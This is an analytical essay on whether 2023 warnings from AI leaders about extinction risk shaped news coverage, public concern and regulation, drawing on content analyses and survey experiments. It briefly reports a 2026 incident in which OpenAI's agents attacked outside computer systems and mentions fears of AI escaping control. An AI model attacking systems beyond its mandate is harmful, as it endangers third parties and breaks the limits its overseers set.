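Calo suggests that the warnings benefit the companies in two ways. Fixing biased or error-prone products costs money and annoys shareholders, whereas he predicts that action against extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. He also thinks that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a technology powerful enough to end the world seems worth buying. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds a political benefit. It argues that a government will help American companies if it believes AI is so powerful that the United States must get it before China.

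Calo believes most of the signers were sincere. Others do not, and UnHerd's *The cynical hysteria around AI* (2023) asks why technology billionaires are "pretending to be scared". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that industry leaders who thought their current systems or the next ones might kill everyone should shut their data centres at once. This is a poor test of sincerity, because a frightened executive might keep them running in the expectation that less careful rivals would carry on regardless. The distraction argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, since an honest warning can also divert attention.

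Swoboda and colleagues raise a better objection. They find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the surge of investment in AI. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that fast, well-funded development then made people worry. They add that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to want more of it. If warnings of catastrophe help sell AI, it is also unclear why Huang and Zuckerberg have mostly played down the danger.

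One possible reply, from O'Sullivan's essay, is that companies without a clear path to profit have to persuade investors that ordinary measures of business don't apply to them, and building "humanity's last invention" would be a good reason why they don't. Nvidia and Meta already make large profits, so they have no such need. This would explain why the warnings came from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a simpler explanation is that people who feared AI founded those companies.

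### Fear as a weapon against small companies

Investors and politicians on the right agree that the warnings served AI companies, but they think it happened through regulatory capture, in which rules are made to serve the firms they govern, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed an old analogy from the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal alcohol. Andreessen cast worried researchers as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from licensing as the bootleggers. Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made similar arguments, and Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

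The argument runs as follows:

1. Fear of catastrophe makes legislators willing to require licences, tests and audits.
2. These requirements cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one.
3. The leaders of large AI companies warn of catastrophe and then ask for such requirements.
4. The resulting rules protect those companies from competition.

A compliance cost that is the same for every company weighs more heavily on small ones. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. But legislators can exempt small companies, and Altman asked them to when he proposed a licensing agency in 2023. A compute threshold has a similar effect, because few small companies can afford to train a model that crosses it. Defenders of the capture argument can reply that this exemption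 will not last. As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies every year, including the start-ups most likely to challenge OpenAI.

Fear may not have made legislators more willing to act, since a legislator can want audits because of biased hiring software without ever thinking about extinction. Asking for a rule in a hearing takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that a company expects to profit from the rule. A company that did expect to profit would also push for the rule once a bill existed, and lobbying records can show whether it lobbied.

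Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* blames donors rather than the chief executives. It holds three donors responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. If that is right, technologists did shape the agenda, but mainly through grants that few newspaper readers heard about. It would also weaken the bootlegger story, because a donor with no licence to protect has less to gain from a licensing law.

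People often conflate the two versions of the complaint, which attribute different aims to the companies. Calo and the *Nature* editors think that talk of extinction helped companies escape regulation, while Andreessen and Sacks think it helped them obtain regulation. A company could in principle want both weak rules on discrimination and strict licences for the largest models. But a law that puts costly duties on the largest companies and spares the small ones would be evidence against both versions.

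Häggström notes that commentators have proposed every possible alliance among people who worry about present harms, people who worry about catastrophe, and "accelerationists" who want AI built as fast as possible. In a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun argued alongside the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. LeCun opposes most regulation of AI research, and Mitchell thinks that talk of existential threats takes attention from more important problems. They agreed that the warnings were overblown, but they agreed on little else.

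### A neglected danger

Those who defend the warnings start from the size of what could go wrong. Their case also has four premises:

1. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves serious attention.
2. Governments were wrong to neglect the possibility of an AI catastrophe.
3. They began to take it seriously because famous people in the industry spoke about it in public.
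4. Attention to catastrophe helps efforts against other harms from AI, or at least does them no damage.

Price, who used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argues for the principle about size and probability, which he shortens to "big bang, low bar". In symbols, if a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking when

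p > C / L

The larger L is, the lower the probability needed to justify the precaution. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests starting with commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI.

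Even that limit is less strict than it sounds. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. A shuttle with a crew of seven and a 1 in 100 chance of failure means 0.07 expected deaths per launch, less than a ten-thousandth as many.

An obvious worry is that this reasoning could justify acting on any threat, however improbable, if the possible loss is large enough. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. A big enough reward makes handing over the wallet look rational, however unlikely the stranger is to deliver it. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so the argument doesn't depend on multiplying a minute chance by an enormous loss.

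His reply depends on the experts' numbers. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) calls such calculations a pretence of rigour that hides how little anyone knows about the future. Price had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that people who must decide have to use rough judgements. The comparison is limited because the engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has built the kind of AI that most of these warnings are about. Price concedes that expertise about AI is less clear-cut.

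The principle also requires only that governments not ignore AI catastrophe. It doesn't specify how much of a budget or legislative session they should devote to it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* makes a related complaint, that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It adds that a pandemic and the war in Ukraine were already under way when the signers put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

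Officials may have considered the danger before 2023 and sensibly put it aside, in which case "neglected" is the wrong word. Price thinks almost nobody is entitled to put it aside. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse, and by the same reasoning, someone who dismisses an extinction risk bears a much heavier burden of proof than someone who raises it. This is convincing about who bears the burden, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real, and Price says he isn't taking a side on that.

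The claim about famous names is historical, and it matters most for the question of technologists' influence. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the Center for AI Safety first showed its statement to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, and that it then spread to the leading laboratories. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, and said many people wrongly believed there were just a handful of "doomers".

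Hendrycks describes a situation in which many people hold a view but each thinks few others do. A list of famous signers corrects that mistake for everyone at once. Chief executives may also be more believable than professors on this subject, because companies rarely say that their own products could kill their customers. Calo regards the same announcement as advertising. Which of them is right depends on how listeners interpreted it, which an experiment can test by varying the speaker.

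Hinton and Bengio, the academic researchers on the list, might have been enough without Altman. But people who think the famous names mattered can point to the Altman hearings in Washington two weeks earlier. The host of the podcast Technically Optimistic says the hearings "seemed to wake up lawmakers on both sides of the aisle", and that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, gave a major speech on AI a little over a month later. This is one observer's impression, and Schumer may already have been planning the speech.

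This account conflicts most directly with the distraction argument in claiming that concerns about different AI risks reinforce one another. One reason to believe this claim is that the remedies overlap. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) compared the two camps in *Views on AI aren't binary* and found that both distrust the companies' promises, want strong regulation, blame competitive pressure for careless development, and support many of the same proposals. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers in AI, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. An outside audit, for example, could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

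The overlap is incomplete. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, admit that someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing about the larger problem. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* grants that talk of rogue superintelligence could interest policymakers in AI safety, but warns that such an emotive subject may backfire. If people came to regard every AI risk as science fiction as a result, the warnings would have hurt both causes.

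### Events, institutions and rival states

The remaining account gives the speakers a smaller part. Different writers supply pieces of it, and together they make this argument:

1. The release of ChatGPT, and later incidents involving AI, made AI a political issue.
2. Journalists and committees had reasons of their own to take up catastrophe.
3. Competition with China limited what governments were willing to do about it.
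4. Technologists who opposed regulation had more power than those who warned.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona gives roughly this account. In a transcript published by Brookings (2026), he says that AI "wasn't that much of a conversation in 2021", though it was starting to come up in the Armed Services Committee as something for the future. "And then ChatGPT showed up", millions of Americans saw that the technology worked, and the Senate began to hold hearings. He mentions no letter or chief executive in this passage. Events followed a similar order in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems before Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei gave the attack as one of his reasons.

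The release of ChatGPT can explain why senators talked about AI, but not why they talked about extinction. Most people who tried it in 2022 saw a program that wrote homework and made up facts. Something else had to connect it with extinction, and the technologists' statements are an obvious candidate.

Freethink's article contains material for a different answer, although its author blames others. Journalists interviewed for it said that decades of films had prepared everyone to expect machines to take over. A writer at the *Guardian* reported that an article on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Given that level of interest, editors might have printed stories about doom even without Musk, quoting Hinton or a novelist instead.

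In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the 2023 and 2024 hearings of the Senate subcommittee that Altman appeared before, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Critics such as O'Sullivan would say that talk of extinction had made the executives indispensable. Swoboda and colleagues think the executives' existing wealth and power better explain their dominance, and point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries while playing down the dangers.

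It is hard to separate events from the actions of technologists, since Altman ran OpenAI when it released ChatGPT. If the launch did more than any speech to put AI on the agenda, a prominent technologist still did it, but by selling a product. His warnings would then deserve little of the credit, which is enough to support this account.

The main dispute about competition with China is whether the rivalry or the warnings came first. The *Nature* editors and the AI Now Institute think that stories about all-powerful AI feed the race between countries, and the institute links these stories to increasingly strict American export controls. If so, the warnings partly caused the rivalry. However, Schiff found that competition was already one of the main frames in American debate about AI between 2017 and 2019, well before the pause letter, so the warnings did not create the rivalry, though they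 may have intensified it.

Governments have also changed direction while the danger, as the warners describe it, stayed the same. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers focused on safety at international meetings in 2023 and 2024, then moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in 2025. This shift could mean that politics overrode the warnings, or that officials simply followed technologists, who were changing direction too. Altman had softened his own warnings by the time of the summit, and three months later he told senators that a system of government approval would be disastrous.

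A structural argument supports the claim about the power of opponents. With equal effort, blocking a bill is easier than passing it, because a bill normally has to survive several stages, including committees, two chambers and a president's or governor's signature. If there are five stages and a bill has an independent 80 percent chance at each, it becomes law about 33 percent of the time. Supporters who make one stage certain raise that figure only to 41 percent, while opponents who halve the chance at one stage cut it to 16 percent.

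Sacks and Huang may have had more influence than the people giving the warnings. Sacks advised the president from inside the government, and Huang sells the chips on which American plans for AI depend. But Sacks also complained of a rush of state laws and blamed Anthropic for it, which suggests that his side was not simply winning. A defender of the account could answer that he had to fight in the states because he had already won in Washington. Even if the account is correct, technologists still mattered, though Sacks and Huang's influence came more from office and commercial position than from their public statements.

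### Telling the accounts apart

People often choose among these accounts according to how likely they think catastrophe is. Bristow and colleagues trace many of the two camps' quarrels, including the one over whether resources are limited, to different estimates of the chance that AI will escape human control. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports a similar finding. It used language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, and extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and causes, and much less over values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unusual group, but the finding helps explain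 much of the anger, since an article about catastrophe that seems overdue to somebody who puts the chance at 10 percent will seem a diversion to somebody who puts it near zero.

They can still agree on how many articles there were and what caused them. Some facts, such as the rise in AI coverage in 2023, can't distinguish between the three accounts because all three predict them. More useful evidence is what happened to attention to present harms, whether fame made a difference, and whether changes followed the statements or the events. The table lists each account's predictions.

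| | Warnings diverted attention and served companies | Warnings raised a neglected danger | Events, institutions and rivalry mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Stories about catastrophe rise after the statements, and stories about present harms fall below the level they would have reached | Stories about catastrophe rise after the statements, most of all when the signers are famous, and stories about present harms hold steady or rise | Coverage follows product launches and incidents, and statements add brief spikes at most |
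| Public concern | People who read about extinction worry less about present harms | People who read about extinction worry more about it and no less about present harms, and a famous speaker adds to the effect | Concern follows people's own use of AI and news of incidents, and the speaker's fame adds little |
| Money | Grants for work on present harms shrink, and companies whose leaders warn find it easier to raise investment | Money for safety research grows after the statements without cuts to work on present harms | Investment follows successful products, and safety grants come mostly from donors who were already committed |
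| Government attention | Hearings and new institutes on extreme risks replace work on discrimination, labour and privacy | Officials take up extreme risks soon after the statements and give them as a reason | Officials act after ChatGPT and after incidents, and change course with elections and competition with China |
| Content of law | Strict duties apply only to hypothetical future systems while present harms go lightly regulated; in the investors' version, licences and fixed costs hurt small companies | Tests and reporting for the most powerful models appear alongside rules on present harms | Few binding rules pass, and opponents delay them, weaken them or override state laws with federal ones |

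## Whether the warnings changed news coverage

To set the news agenda, the technologists' warnings would have had to make newspapers write more about catastrophe than they otherwise would have. A chief executive can appear in hundreds of articles about AI without having that effect, because journalists also seek comment on new products, share prices and lawsuits. Researchers have counted who gets quoted and which risks get covered, but they have seldom connected the two.

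### Who gets quoted

Industry already featured heavily in AI news before the 2023 letters. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen led a study at Oxford's Reuters Institute on British coverage of AI. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that 33 percent of the unique sources in the articles came from industry, almost twice academia's share, and that nearly 60 percent of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement.

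The second figure is some evidence of agenda-setting, since companies were prompting AI news, but they did so mostly with promotional material. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". A newspaper that relied on company announcements would have printed little about catastrophe, even in years when Musk was warning of it.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted the people in the *New York Times*'s AI articles from January to March 2024 and closely analysed how journalists presented them. People who worked in commercial technology made up 67 percent of those quoted and 61 percent of those mentioned. Only 3.5 percent of those mentioned came from civil society organisations. Journalists called industry insiders "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside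 expert".

These numbers cover one newspaper over three months, and Barakat does not say how many articles they come from. Without figures from an earlier period, they can't show whether the 2023 letters made industry more prominent in coverage. They also include every engineer and product manager along with Altman and Musk.

Being quoted might still matter if sources influence what journalists write. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) has the best evidence on this. The study covered 208 articles with AI as a central topic, published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, generally with high agreement. People from companies appeared in 155 of the articles and activists in eight. When everyone cited had a stake in the AI product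 under discussion, 71 percent of articles stressed benefits over costs, compared with 12 percent when nobody cited had such a stake.

Some of that gap probably exists because reporters who have already decided to write a critical article are more likely to call a critic. Even among articles that cited only people with a stake, costs outweighed benefits in 21 percent, because the journalists added their own criticism. The figure was 38 percent at the *New York Times* and 7 percent at the *Wall Street Journal*.

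Writing an opinion piece is closer to agenda-setting than being quoted, because the writer chooses the subject. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded who wrote 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI, drawn from a search covering January 2000 to October 2023. Academics wrote 31, people from companies 15, politicians 14, and campaigning or other non-governmental groups 10. Academics and company employees wrote the other four together. Eleven pieces argued mainly about long-term risk and 31 about short-term risk. Academics alone wrote eight of the 11 and wrote two more with people from industry. One mathematician accounted for four of the 11. None of the 15 computer scientists among the academic authors wrote about long-term risk.

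In Sweden, a handful of professors raised the subject of AI catastrophe, and the technologists hardly wrote about it. One piece in the sample, published on 18 February 2023, a month before the pause letter, accused leading AI companies of playing "Russian roulette". The sample is small and leaves out ordinary news reports, where foreign chief executives are more likely to appear. The Swedish professors may also have been responding to a debate that technologists had helped start abroad.

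### Musk v. OpenAI and other rivalries

A technologist's fame can attract news coverage that leaves out the danger he describes. Barakat gives an example from a related subject. When a court dismissed a lawsuit by Musk's company X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online hate speech, the *New York Times* quoted the group's head defending its right to do research. The article then discussed Musk's other lawsuits rather than the growing obstacles such researchers face. Barakat also found that the newspaper tended to present AI news as a contest between heroes and villains, such as Anthropic against OpenAI.

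Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, suits this kind of reporting well. Musk accused the company of abandoning its founding promise to develop AI for humanity's benefit. The case was connected to catastrophic risk because he and Altman had founded OpenAI partly out of fear of uncontrolled AI. But a court can decide whether the company broke that promise without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

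A trial also gives reporters something new every day, such as a witness, an old email or an insult from one famous man to another. Reporters writing about the risk of losing control of AI have no such supply of events unless something has just gone wrong, so an editor with room for one AI story will often have good reason to choose the trial. The trial can also displace the warnings within an article. Once Musk and Altman are opponents in court, a reporter is likely to treat a warning from either man as a move against the other, and readers then learn about the speaker's motives rather than whether the warning is right.

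The trial could have had the opposite effect, since testimony about why OpenAI began as a nonprofit gives journalists a reason to explain what its founders feared. Researchers could check this by collecting all articles that mention both Musk and OpenAI and comparing the share that describe a specific danger from AI before, during and after the trial. If the share fell while the number of articles rose, coverage of Musk and Altman would have grown while focusing less on their warnings.

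### Which risks get covered

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most direct estimate of how much AI news concerns extinction. The researchers retrieved 42,853 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. The model GPT-4o then picked out 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that described a negative effect of AI, summarised each effect and sorted the summaries into categories. The researchers analysed the six categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases that human coders had found. An article could count in more than one category.

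| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

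Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of all the AI articles retrieved. Discrimination alone appeared in 13 percent of the articles about harms, nearly twice as many as existential risk. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of extinction dominated the news for any long period.

The percentages fit better with a short burst of coverage, since they are averages over 34 months and could easily hide a few weeks in the middle of 2023 when extinction was widely covered. They also give every article equal weight, so the June 2023 cover of *TIME*, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY", counts for no more than a paragraph on a local news site. GPT-4o's coding was also rough. It scored 0.60 out of a possible 1 against 1,060 summaries the researchers had labelled themselves, and it put about 15 percent of those in a plainly wrong category.

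In their other study, which covered six countries over the same months, Allaham and colleagues sorted harms with a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of existing lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with this scheme, scoring 0.90 on 300 labelled summaries. The final sample was 12,385 articles. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of South African articles and 25.1 percent of Israeli ones, while British outlets wrote most about malicious use. The scheme has no separate category for extinction, which it groups with ordinary malfunctions under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". About 20 percent of American articles fitted that heading.

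American outlets emphasized different AI dangers depending on their politics. Left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI that might wipe out humanity or escape control. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared more often in articles from right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in those from left-leaning ones (6.8 percent). Every outlet could report the same warnings from Musk and Altman, so editors must have had considerable influence over how those warnings were covered.

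Counting articles on present harms can be a misleading way to test the distraction argument. In the six-country study, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-leaning ones, but the articles from right-leaning outlets were often about AI bias against conservatives. The count could therefore hold steady even if coverage of the harms that Gebru and her colleagues had in mind declined.

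*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) offers an explanation for gloomy AI news that doesn't involve the warnings. Piper and Pearman had two language models state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers controlled for how negative the articles were in general.

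That adjustment may remove too much, because if the warnings made AI stories more negative, that negativity is part of their effect. A simpler comparison in the same paper avoids this problem. Piper and Pearman also drew 4,000 articles that were not really about AI. American and Canadian journalists wrote cautiously about AI, but they were negative less often than in the other sample, with 33.1 percent of AI articles negative compared with 40.8 percent of the others. The two models' keyword choices agreed only moderately, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

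### Before and after ChatGPT

Musk, Hawking and Altman had all warned of human extinction or something close to it by 2015. Whatever their effect at the time, these warnings left little trace in three leading American newspapers in 2021 and 2022. Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles from those years and found that only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Just over half mentioned the technology's shortcomings. Most articles contained neither grand promises about AI nor complaints that it had failed to live up to them, but the complaints were more common than the promises. This caution was about whether AI worked. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of articles, while costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent.

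ChatGPT arrived five months after that sample ended. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before the launch with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the United States, Britain and India. They used software to label the situation each sentence about AI described, such as somebody giving a warning or something being at risk. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share containing at least one sentence about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

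Multiplying these figures gives about 50 articles a month that mentioned danger before the launch and about 377 after it. If the share mentioning danger had stayed at 37.7 percent, there would still have been about 317 a month. So roughly four-fifths of the increase came from growth in AI news overall, and a fifth from the rise in that share. This supports the view that events mattered more than speeches.

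The content did change noticeably, though. Sentences in which somebody warned of something became three times as common relative to other sentences. Among 400 sentences about danger that the researchers read by hand, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. Specific abuses such as fraud accounted for much of this shift, but mentions of vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled. Some of the extra warnings must have come from Musk or Altman, but the software did not distinguish them from others, such as a school's warning about cheating.

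The study ends on 31 May 2023, ten weeks after the pause letter and one day after the extinction statement. It divides the year at ChatGPT's launch, so it groups the 16 weeks before the pause letter with the ten weeks after it.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) scored a smaller set of headlines for "AI anxiety" and reported the results by month. The 1,682 headlines came from ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, and were published between June 2022 and May 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the average score fell by 7 percent in national newspapers and rose by 61 percent in regional ones, many of which had hardly covered AI before. In both groups, the score began to decline in March 2023, the month of the pause letter.

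The score is a poor measure of fear, so this result is only weak evidence against the claim that the letter caused a wave of fear. The score combines nine features of a headline, including its pronouns, its question marks and whether AI is the grammatical subject, and only one of the nine records mentions of danger. The number of headlines also kept growing, from 44 in November to 446 in May, so the number of frightening headlines could have been much higher in May even though the average headline was calmer.

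Techdirt's *2023*, which is critical of the coverage, traces a competition for ever more alarming headlines to a *New York Times* story about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer called the story one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. It appeared in February, before either letter. If the competition did start there, editors already wanted alarming stories about AI, and the letters gave them more.

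A week after the extinction statement came out, Columbia Journalism Review suggested that expert debate about the danger seemed to make AI an existential question, even if the experts disagreed, and that reporters might have to get used to covering it that way. This is one publication's view and doesn't show what newsrooms went on to do.

The warnings may have affected the language of AI news more than the amount. João Magalhães and Rik Smit read AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their findings. All three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons, and often assumed that its arrival was unavoidable, whatever it might bring. Musk and the extinction statement had both made the nuclear comparison, but it is obvious enough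 that journalists might have made it on their own. Magalhães thinks the assumption of inevitability served big technology companies, because it left little room for people who want to refuse the technology altogether.

### How to isolate the effect of a warning

No published study appears to measure coverage of extinction just before and just after either letter. The table shows what each content analysis can establish instead.

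| Study | Period | What it shows | Position relative to the 2023 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen's British study, reported by Nielsen | Published 2018 | Who is quoted, and what prompts articles | Before both |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | Who is quoted, and how AI is framed | Before both |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 to May 2023 | How often articles mention danger | Divided at ChatGPT's launch |
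| Sanguinetti and Palomo | June 2022 to May 2023 | Tone of headlines | Monthly, but not specific to extinction |
| Magalhães and Smit | June 2020 to September 2023 | How AI is framed | Both letters fall inside one period |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 2000 to October 2023 | Who starts arguments, and about which risks | Too few articles to compare months |
| Barakat | January to March 2024 | Who is quoted | After both |
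| Piper and Pearman | January 2022 to September 2024 | How AI is framed | Both letters fall inside one period |
| Allaham and colleagues, both studies | January 2022 to October 2024 | Which risks are covered | Both letters fall inside one period |

A better study would take daily counts from a fixed set of outlets, starting several months before March 2023 and ending several months after the extinction statement. Human coders, or a model tested against them, would separate articles mainly about extinction or loss of control from articles about present harms and from routine product news. Product news would serve as the comparison, since GPT-4 increased it and the pause letter had little reason to. If E is the number of extinction articles per week, B the number of product articles, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the letter, the estimated effect is

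R = (E₁ / E₀) / (B₁ / B₀)

As a hypothetical example, suppose extinction articles rose from 10 to 40 a week while product articles rose from 200 to 300. If extinction articles had grown only as fast as product articles, there would have been 15 a week. R is then 40/15, or about 2.7, and the other 25 articles count as the letter's effect.

This assumes that GPT-4 alone would have increased extinction articles and product news in the same proportion. The assumption would fail if the model alarmed journalists more than it impressed them. The eight days between GPT-4's release and the letter offer a partial check, because extinction articles should not have grown faster than product news in that time. The same formula, with articles about present harms in place of E, would test whether extinction coverage crowded them out. A value below 1 would mean that those articles had not kept pace with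 AI news in general.

Even if R were large, the signers' fame might not be the reason. Goudarzi (2023) reported the extinction statement for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day it appeared, listing Altman first, then Hassabis and Hinton. Coders could record whom each article names, then look at articles published a month or two later that discuss extinction without mentioning the letters or their signers. A lasting rise in such articles would be much better evidence that the signers had changed the agenda than a burst of articles quoting Altman, which would show that Altman himself was newsworthy.

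The warnings of September 2026 came too late for all of these studies, but they are easier to separate from one another. Articles published between Coxon's post and the chief executives' statements can't be a response to Amodei, Musk or Altman, so they show how much coverage an employee's warning attracted before the executives spoke. The following week is harder to interpret, because coverage of Coxon's story might have kept growing without them, and President Trump's dismissal was news in itself.

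## Whether talk of extinction drew public concern away from present harms

Extinction took up only a small part of AI news, but a few alarming stories could still have changed what people worried about. If the critics of 2023 were right about the public, hearing that AI might kill everyone should have made people worry less about biased software, fraud and lost jobs. Researchers can test this with survey experiments, which give more direct evidence than is available for newspapers or governments.

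### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three studies in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but people who do online surveys for money may know more about AI than the general public.

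Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read five about present harms, which Hoes and Gilardi call immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone or politics. They didn't compare speakers, so the results can't show whether a warning from Musk has more effect than the same warning from a professor.

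Participants then answered up to three kinds of question about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. They came to think that this capability question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

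The table shows how the people who read about extinction differed from the control group, in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
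| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

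Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. It did not lower their ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, which rose in both February and June, though the June increase was small enough to be chance. In June, all four groups rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

One result fits the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. Problems such as biased hiring programs may well seem minor compared with human extinction. The adjusted P value was 0.051, which is too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to justify ignoring the result.

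The June experiment is a better guide, because it was larger and each participant rated every statement about present harms instead of one. There the difference was +0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. That P value corresponds to an estimate 0.76 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is 0.11/0.76, or about 0.145, and the 95 percent range is

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.145, or roughly −0.17 to +0.39

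A fall of more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale is therefore unlikely. The same calculation gives lower limits of −0.18 for the likelihood of present harms and −0.11 for AI's capability to cause them, so five headlines about extinction distract people only slightly, if at all.

Answers to the impact question may also be unreliable. Participants were asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, and on average they rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, which is strange if they took the question literally. Some may have been rating how much the subject mattered to them.

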